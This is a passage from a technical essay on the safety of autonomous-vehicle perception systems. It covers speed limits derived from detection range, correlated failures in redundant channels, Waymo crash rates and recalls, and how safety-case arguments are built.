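Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the 7,565 obstacles that the vehicle could have hit, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The remaining 10 all involved one vehicle, which the program had detected but split into two boxes. On this reading, the program missed nothing. But the test counted the same vehicle again in each new frame, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent trials. If each scene counts as one trial, the result shows only that the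 program misses an obstacle in fewer than about 17 per cent of such scenes.

### From detection range to speed limit

If the safety layer detects an obstacle at distance D, the vehicle can stop for it as long as its speed is at most

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the rate of braking and L is the delay before the brakes act. For the shuttle, a = 4, L = 0.5 and D = 12, which gives √100 − 2 = 8 metres per second, its normal speed.

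Bad weather lowers this limit. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues assume that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, a range of 75 metres falls to 7.5 metres, and the shuttle may drive at no more than 6 metres per second. In dense fog, the range falls to 75 centimetres. The theorem does not apply within 6.7 metres, so it supports no speed in these conditions. Even in clear weather, the shuttle comes within 6.7 metres of an obstacle while braking, so the developers would have to add low-mounted lidars or make sure that the shuttle never releases the brakes before it has stopped.

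The formula also assumes that the brakes perform as stated. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a later design for aircraft that land vertically, which replaces fixed assumptions about the vehicle's controls with checks during operation.

Bansal and colleagues tested the car version in 2,400 simulated runs in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stopped vehicle from the mission layer's output. The formula gave a speed limit of 17.7 metres per second for this car. At starting speeds below the limit, the car with the safety layer did as well as one that braked from the start of the run, but above the limit it crashed more often.

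This guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the shuttle's path. It also covers only obstacles that the mission layer has missed entirely. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the safety layer brakes for a deer that the mission layer has not detected. Once the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two outcomes.

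This rule would create a gap for the shuttle. If the detector lists a person as a post, the safety layer finds a matching entry and does not intervene. The shuttle's controller brakes only for pedestrians, so neither channel stops the shuttle. The developers would have to make the controller brake for any obstacle in the path.

### Multiplying two failure rates

A common argument for a second channel uses statistics instead of proof. The company Mobileye divides its perception system into one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. It argues that this makes the subsystems more independent, in the sense that the probability of both missing a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it.

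If the argument holds, it greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose each subsystem misses a critical object in 1 hour out of 10,000. By the rule n ≈ 3 / p, demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 failure-free hours for each subsystem. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, which would take about 300 million hours to demonstrate directly. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* gives figures of the same order, with tens of thousands of hours for separate subsystems and hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data first. The saving depends on the subsystems failing independently, because otherwise the rates can't simply be multiplied.

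Mobileye uses the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for driving decisions and aims for these decisions never to cause an accident. For perception, it aims to maximize the average time between errors that inevitably lead to a crash. It suggests that regulators could start by requiring automated vehicles to go about as long between failures as human drivers do. Its description of the safety method mentions, as evidence, offline tests on data from billions of miles of driver-assistance use, but gives no failure rate for either subsystem and no rate of joint failures. Without the joint rate, a reader cannot check the multiplication.

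### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the same assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should work well if programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work and ran every version on a million random test cases.

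Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson, quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, at the 99 per cent confidence level, for the problem they studied.

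Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two experimenters replied that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions cheap, though this does not make the versions' failures any more independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with versions produced this way.

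Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together although their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. One version's pfd is the average of θ over the operational profile, while the probability that two versions both fail is the average of θ². These are related by

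average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term on the right. It is therefore correct only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of the shuttle's scenes are hard, and each of two channels fails on 10 per cent of the hard scenes and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 scenes, and multiplying the rates predicts a joint failure once in a million. But both fail in 10 per cent of 10 per cent of the hard scenes:

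0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000. If one channel has failed, the scene must be a hard one, so the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing too, not 0.1 per cent.

The scenes that are hard for a camera may differ from those that are hard for a lidar. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, and shows that such diversity makes joint failures less likely. In the extended model, a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. The table keeps the figures from the example but changes how much the two channels' hard scenes overlap.

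| Share of the camera's hard scenes that are also hard for the lidar | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | never |
| 1% | 1 scene in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates gives the right answer if their failures overlap by 1 per cent, as they would by chance. Low sun dazzles a camera but should affect a lidar much less, which reduces the overlap. Fog affects both sensors, and so does mud if it splashes over both. The lidar subsystem may also contain a neural network. If that network learned from the same kinds of scene as the camera's, it could be weak on the same rare ones.

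The developers would have to measure how often both channels fail together, which takes as long as the test they hoped to avoid. To show that joint failures happen less than once in a million encounters, they need 3 million encounters without one, which takes 164 years at 50 a day. Recording how often the lidar fails when the camera does would take just as long. In 30,000 encounters the camera fails about 30 times. If the lidar never fails on those occasions, the developers can conclude only that its failure rate there is below about 10 per cent, and so that joint failures happen in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 encounters. A failure-free test of the whole system over 30,000 encounters would have shown the same. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence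 for extremely reliable software.

A second channel can still be well worth having. Even with complete overlap, the example's second channel prevents nine out of ten failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Knight and Leveson's own data show considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus flight controls have apparently had no critical failure where the design used diverse software. But engineers lack a way to calculate the benefit for a particular system.

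### Multiplying by the chance of a flaw

Littlewood and Rushby show that a proof can supply part of this calculation. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

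For such a second channel, they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. This gives the bound

P(both channels fail) ≤ pfd of the first × P(the second is imperfect)

If the second channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. If it is imperfect, the conservative assumption is that it fails whenever the first one does. The system can then fail only if the first channel fails on a given demand and the second has a flaw. These two probabilities can be multiplied because a flaw is a permanent property of the second channel. When the camera misses someone, the scene is probably hard, but this does not change the chance that the lidar channel has a flaw.

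If the shuttle's camera channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the second channel is imperfect, the bound is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 joint failure in 100,000. The 1 per cent is not a failure rate. It expresses how far an assessor doubts the second channel after examining the proof, the specification, the tools and the test results. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of making such estimates. If the second channel fails even once during the final tests, the claim of perfection is lost.

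An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If the first channel fails in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels:

P(both channels fail) ≤ C + 0.001 × 0.01

They suggest C = 0.00001, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common causes in British civil nuclear systems. The bound then doubles to 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would remain just above 1 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later return to the problem of linked doubts in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

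### When the specification leaves something out

For the bound, a channel is perfect only if it never fails dangerously, however long it operates. A proof shows only that the channel meets its specification. If the specification omits a type of obstacle, the theorem can be true even though the channel is imperfect. An open trench, for example, does not rise above the road, so the lidar theorem does not guarantee that the safety layer will detect it.

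The shuttle's developers already know of demands that the theorem doesn't cover, including pedestrians in fog and people who step into the path. Until they can show that the second channel handles these, they have to set its probability of imperfection to 1. The bound is then 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which is no better than the camera channel's failure rate.

They can recover some of the benefit by applying the bound only where the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose 1 in 10 of the camera channel's failures happens outside those conditions, and the second channel gets no credit there. Leaving aside common causes, the bound becomes

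0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. More than 90 per cent of this figure comes from the cases outside the theorem, so a more thorough proof of the same theorem would hardly lower it. The important quantity is the share of the camera's failures that lie outside, which may be much larger than the share of encounters. If fog is present in only 1 encounter in 100 but causes half of the camera's failures, the second channel can prevent at most the other half.

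### A warning without effect

The rule that decides when the second channel may intervene needs the same scrutiny. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two engines lost power because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to pump fuel between the tanks. The aircraft used the one with the better health rating, but a fault prevented it from sending commands to the pumps.

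A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew when they were low. But the computer that displays warnings ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added the condition to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers normally had better data.

The shuttle's developers would face the same temptation. Either channel can stop the vehicle, so a second channel adds its own false stops to those of the first. Passengers would soon complain if the shuttle braked because the lidar detected steam from a manhole. The developers might then let the safety layer brake only when the camera's confidence was low. Under that rule, if the camera reported a clear road with high confidence, the shuttle could drive into the student behind the cardboard even though the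 lidar had detected the sheet.

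## What have deployed systems shown about rare failures?

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to show how often they crash. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, publishes its crashes and mileage, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These figures describe whole vehicles, including their planning software and remote staff, so they do not give the failure rate of a perception system. Reports on individual failures provide some evidence about perception, because many of them establish what the car had detected.

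### Crash rates

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, excluding freeways. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports, and the intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
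|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.34 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 |

A crash counts if something touched the Waymo car, regardless of who caused it, and the injured person can be anyone involved. The upper end of the interval for injury crashes is about a fifth of the human rate. The reduction was larger at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169.

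*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85 per cent fewer serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. In the latest mileage data, those reductions are 95 and 93 per cent.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human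 drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40).

Fifty million miles is too few to estimate the rates of rarer types of crash precisely. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, which gives a ratio of 0.24 with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. Three involved cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's cars could be either much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers are. Waymo's newer figures suggest they are much safer, with 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

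### Objections to the human benchmark

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area and count only police-reported crashes. Correcting their figure for unreported crashes would raise it to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from where the miles were driven.

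Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers even when the comparison is biased against it. Its rate for all injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, which is 55 per cent lower than the 1.49 for only police-reported injury crashes among human drivers in the four areas that Teoh and colleagues studied.

Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than the average human driver does not make a vehicle safe, because that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Some of the reduction in crashes might also come from the cars being newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that addressed this by adding a benchmark of recent models with modern driver assistance. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than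 those cars and 92 per cent fewer than the driving population as a whole, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

About half the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. The estimate covers the share of crashes that cause an injury, not how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is on board, show a similar reduction.

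Researchers also depend on the companies' own accounts of crashes. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these accounts and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classed 20 as too minor to report to the police, and none of those 20 accounts mentioned the airbag. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to how operators frame the events.

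### What the mileage can show about deaths

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. National figures have been lower since 2014, around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). One reason is that the local figure counts each vehicle in a fatal crash separately, as Waymo's figures do. At the local rate, we would expect human drivers to have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

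The rule for tests with few failures gives the distance a fleet must cover to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower than this:

| Fatal crashes in the record | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

Waymo's mileage would therefore be enough to show a fatal crash rate below the human rate if its record contained no more than one fatal crash. The company counts any fatal crashes among its three crashes with serious injury or worse and does not report them separately. It says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Even a record with no fatal crashes would show only that the rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is half the human rate.

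One more fatal crash could change the conclusion, whether or not the Waymo did anything wrong. Police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) said that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. That crash happened after the June cut-off and outside the areas in Waymo's comparison.

The record also combines many versions of the software. If one version drove 20 million miles before being replaced, it would have about 13 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, compared with 75 for human drivers, which is enough to compare injury crash rates. But if that version had no fatal crashes, those miles would show only that its fatal crash rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about seven times the human rate.

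### Rare and unspecified situations

Crash rates do not explain why a system failed. A situation is rare if it seldom occurs under the operational profile. It is unspecified if the developers never stated what the vehicle should do in it, or stated it wrongly. Unspecified situations may be quite common. More driving can expose a rare situation, but an unspecified one may already be in the recordings, where someone has to notice that the requirement is missing.

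Teoh and colleagues single out two crashes that shut down driverless programmes. In one, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

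Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. People often cross there, so this was mainly an unspecified situation. A braking proof like the shuttle's would have remained true, because the system never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian. A rule that an object must keep the same class from frame to frame would have raised an alarm seconds before the crash, but the alarm would have helped only if the system slowed down in response. Uber's software instead delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

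In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her. According to the technical report Cruise commissioned, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A camera had her legs in view, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

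This situation was rare, and the specification was also incomplete. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor collision unless someone may be under the car. The lidar theorem in the previous section would not have helped, since it excludes the area closest to the vehicle. A rule that the car must stay still after hitting a pedestrian until someone has checked would have worked if the software had kept a record of the pedestrian in front of the car just before the impact.

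Some failures involve ordinary objects. In 2024 Waymo recalled its cars after one hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The company said its software had assigned the pole too low a damage score, which is a different error from failing to detect it. In 2025 Waymo issued another recall over collisions with gates and chains. The lidar channel proposed for the shuttle could miss a thin chain across the road if it hung between two beams.

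### Stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. This situation is common, since a bus may make dozens of stops in a morning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. The cars had initially responded to the bus, so detecting it was not enough to ensure that they waited.

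By 5 December 2025, the Austin school district knew of 20 such incidents that school year and the Atlanta district knew of six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In one of the Austin incidents, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car became one of six vehicles to pass the bus during that stop.

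The system did much of what a good runtime monitor should do: it referred an uncertain case to a remote worker while the car was stopped. The worker acted as a second channel, but gave the wrong answer. If the car had needed both its own software and the worker to find the signals inactive, that answer alone would not have let it proceed. This rule would also make cars wait longer behind buses whose signals really were off.

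No crash occurred, so the incident does not affect the injury rates above, and neither does any illegal pass without contact. School districts counted the incidents in Austin and Atlanta, but most other near misses have no comparable observer. If a car overlooks a pedestrian who steps back in time, there may be no public record. Crash reports have also become less useful as an early warning because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025.

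Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate from the 26 incidents without knowing how many stopped buses its cars encountered. The incidents still show that a low overall crash rate can coexist with repeated failures in one identifiable situation.

### Hazards that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a San Antonio road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the water carried the car into a creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane.

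The cars had detected the water but responded wrongly, so a better detector would not have solved this problem. An alarm for unusual images would have given the planning software little new information. The lidar theorem does not cover standing water or an open trench. The developers needed to require the cars to stop unless they could establish that the water was shallow enough to cross. Floods are rare on most streets, but road safety campaigns have warned drivers about them for years.

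On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road near a school from behind a stopped vehicle. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before contact, and that a peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

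This comparison assumes that both drivers approach at 17 miles per hour. With constant braking over a fixed distance, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds stays the same. For the Waymo car it was

17² − 6² = 253

and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped the car completely from any speed below about 16 miles per hour. This is only a rough estimate, because a slower car would have reached the child's path at a different moment. But it supports the question NHTSA is asking, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, which is whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the permitted speed beside such a vehicle would depend on how fast the developers assume a child might run out.

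In a third case, a Waymo car correctly detected an officer's signal to stop but did not retain that information. On 8 May 2026, the car stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the recall filing on the car news site AutoSpies. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer.

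Temporal logic can express the missing requirement in one line:

G( stop → (halted U go) )

Here U means "until", so after a signal to stop, the car must remain halted until it receives a signal to go. A monitor with this rule would have raised an alarm as soon as the car moved, even with the officer out of sight. Like the rule about vanishing pedestrians, this rule depends on a correct first detection, which the car had made in this case.

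### Closed lanes and repeated failures

Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, which shows how hard it is to learn from repeated failures. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars entered construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven cars did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to the recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), those seven cars drove between the cones marking the closure.

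NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, so the public explanation does not settle which of the two needed fixing. Construction zones are common, and so is the rule against entering them. A second channel that searched only for obstacles might have found every cone and still let the car through, because there was room to drive between them and the channel would not have recognised that they marked a zone the car should not enter.

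The 13 entries also happened on just three days, because cars with the same software met the same closures, so statistically they are closer to three independent observations than 13. The same applies to successes. A hundred cars that drive past one set of cones correctly provide much less evidence than one car that handles a hundred different closures. A large fleet gathers mileage quickly, but it can also repeat one mistake in many places at once. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and left groups of Waymo cars standing at intersections.

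Waymo began updating its software on 16 June to detect and avoid closed zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a notice based on federal recall data. AutoSpies reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The Straits Times reports that none of the closed-lane events behind the new recall caused a collision or injury. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would have excluded any crash in these events because they happened on freeways.

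The school bus fix has a similar history. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin district counted 19 incidents in November 2025, at least five of them after Waymo had assured it that an update had solved the problem. Waymo said it had repaired the affected cars by 17 November, and the district then issued a citation for a twentieth incident. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

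Developers can test a fix by replaying the recordings that prompted it, but this gives weak evidence about new encounters. If an updated car handled all 20 Austin incidents correctly, and those incidents were a fair sample, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 14 per cent of similar encounters. The actual evidence would be weaker, because the developers would have used the same incidents to design the fix. The test would also provide almost no evidence about how the car handles police officers, floods or closed lanes.

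In November 2026 the California regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide while it works on another remedy. Avoiding freeways takes closed freeway lanes out of the cars' operational design domain, but does not make the cars better at recognising them.

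## How should a claim of trustworthiness be worded and argued?

When Waymo stopped driving on freeways, it had less to prove about its cars, even though their software had not changed. Engineers set out what they have to prove, and how they prove it, in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for the shuttle therefore covers one route and one way of operating, and a second campus would need its own.

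### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS) that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. Engineers therefore break such a claim into subclaims until they can check each one.

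For the shuttle, the claim might be that it stops before reaching a pedestrian. Three subclaims support it: the pedestrian is on the object list in time, the controller signals the brakes in time, and the brakes perform as stated. The argument also needs a side claim that nothing else can prevent the stop. If all four are true, the main claim must be true, so the step is deductive. Without the side claim, the subclaims only make the main claim likely.

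In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend deductive steps wherever possible, because every doubt must then be about a particular statement. If nobody has considered wet leaves on the road, a reviewer can find the omission by asking what evidence supports the side claim.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence against a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence for a claim does not establish it. For example, a recording of a detector missing a pedestrian rebuts the claim that the detector never misses anyone.

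An undercutting defeater would be that the reviewers of the shuttle's test recordings watched only the encounters in the detector's log. They would have found no missed pedestrians, however many there were, because the log has no entries for pedestrians the detector never detected. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses a third term, "undermining", for defeaters that concern unreliable evidence, and reserves "undercutting" for gaps in the reasoning.

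Looking for defeaters can also improve the wording of a claim. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, an analyst starts from a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures in between don't count, so the analyst instead claims that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and that there were no other failures. The analyst then questions whether the method of judging the results was sound and whether the tested software was the software in use.

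Evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of its weight, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the philosophy of science, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for evidence that is about equally likely either way.

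Suppose the shuttle's detector misses either 1 pedestrian in 10,000, as its developers claim, or 1 in 2,000, like the detector in the long-tail example. A run of 1,000 encounters without a miss has a probability of 0.905 in the first case and 0.606 in the second, so its weight is 0.20. A run of 30,000 without a miss has a weight above 0.999. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer a rough judgement of "low", "medium" or "high" to a calculated number, but they want engineers to make the comparison.

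A safety case is called indefeasible when its authors have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but someone must have examined each one and decided to accept it. Until then the case is incomplete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack safety case that considers only financial harm.

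An argument with many subclaims needs very high confidence in each one. If a claim depends on 20 independent subclaims and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, the assessor's confidence that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts, and 20 doubts of 5 per cent leave no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 more elaborate methods and found that each could give implausible results.

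### Evidence about a learned component

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies safety cases to components that learn from data. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and part of the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, although the system ran only in a simulator and within a very narrow operational design domain.

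The second stage turns a requirement about the road into one about the network's output. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the network, this becomes a rule that no box it draws may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that draws no boxes would satisfy this rule, so the developers also need a limit on missed pedestrians.

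AMLAS accepts both tests and formal proofs as evidence, but developers who use a proof have to justify why the proved property adequately represents the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that local robustness is usually an adequate representation. Knowing that small changes in pixel values don't change a network's answer on one image is little help in predicting how it will perform in rain. They consider such a result meaningful only if someone can translate the size of the change into something relevant to the task, such as a steering angle.

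Bloomfield and colleagues, of the TIGARS project, are more critical and conclude that robustness proved at single points "fails to support or provide evidence for system robustness". Besides the problem that nobody can certify every image in advance, they object that the region's size is usually arbitrary and that pixel differences are a poor guide to what people see. Two images can have the same pixel difference from a photograph even though one looks identical to it and the other looks quite different. An attacker could simply cover a stop sign, without needing the invisible image changes that researchers often cite to justify this kind of robustness.

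The report also criticized verifiers for handling only small networks. They can now handle larger ones, but a local robustness proof still means the same thing. A detector that overlooks people behind cardboard is about as likely to be proved robust on a photograph of someone in plain view as a detector that finds them. By the formula above, such a proof is therefore almost no evidence of whether a detector finds people behind cardboard. It could still support a much narrower claim, such as that a slight change in brightness does not alter the detector's answer on that photograph.

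Bloomfield and colleagues had more success with static analysis, which searches program code for faults without running it. They ran a commercial tool on the YOLO detector's code and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and, in a demonstration program for live video, two processes that could use the same image data at once. In a vehicle, the last fault could corrupt an image and cause the detector to miss an object. This evidence supports a claim about the code around the network, and developers can fix most of the faults without retraining it.

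### "The perception system is verified safe"

Suppose the shuttle's operator wants to print this sentence in a brochure. The developers have the proof about the braking controller, local robustness proofs for some test photographs, and a record of 1,000 encounters without a missed pedestrian. A reader would have to take five unsupported steps to get from this evidence to the sentence.

| Unsupported step | What is missing |
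|---|---|
| From the controller to the perception system | The theorem about the controller takes the object list as given |
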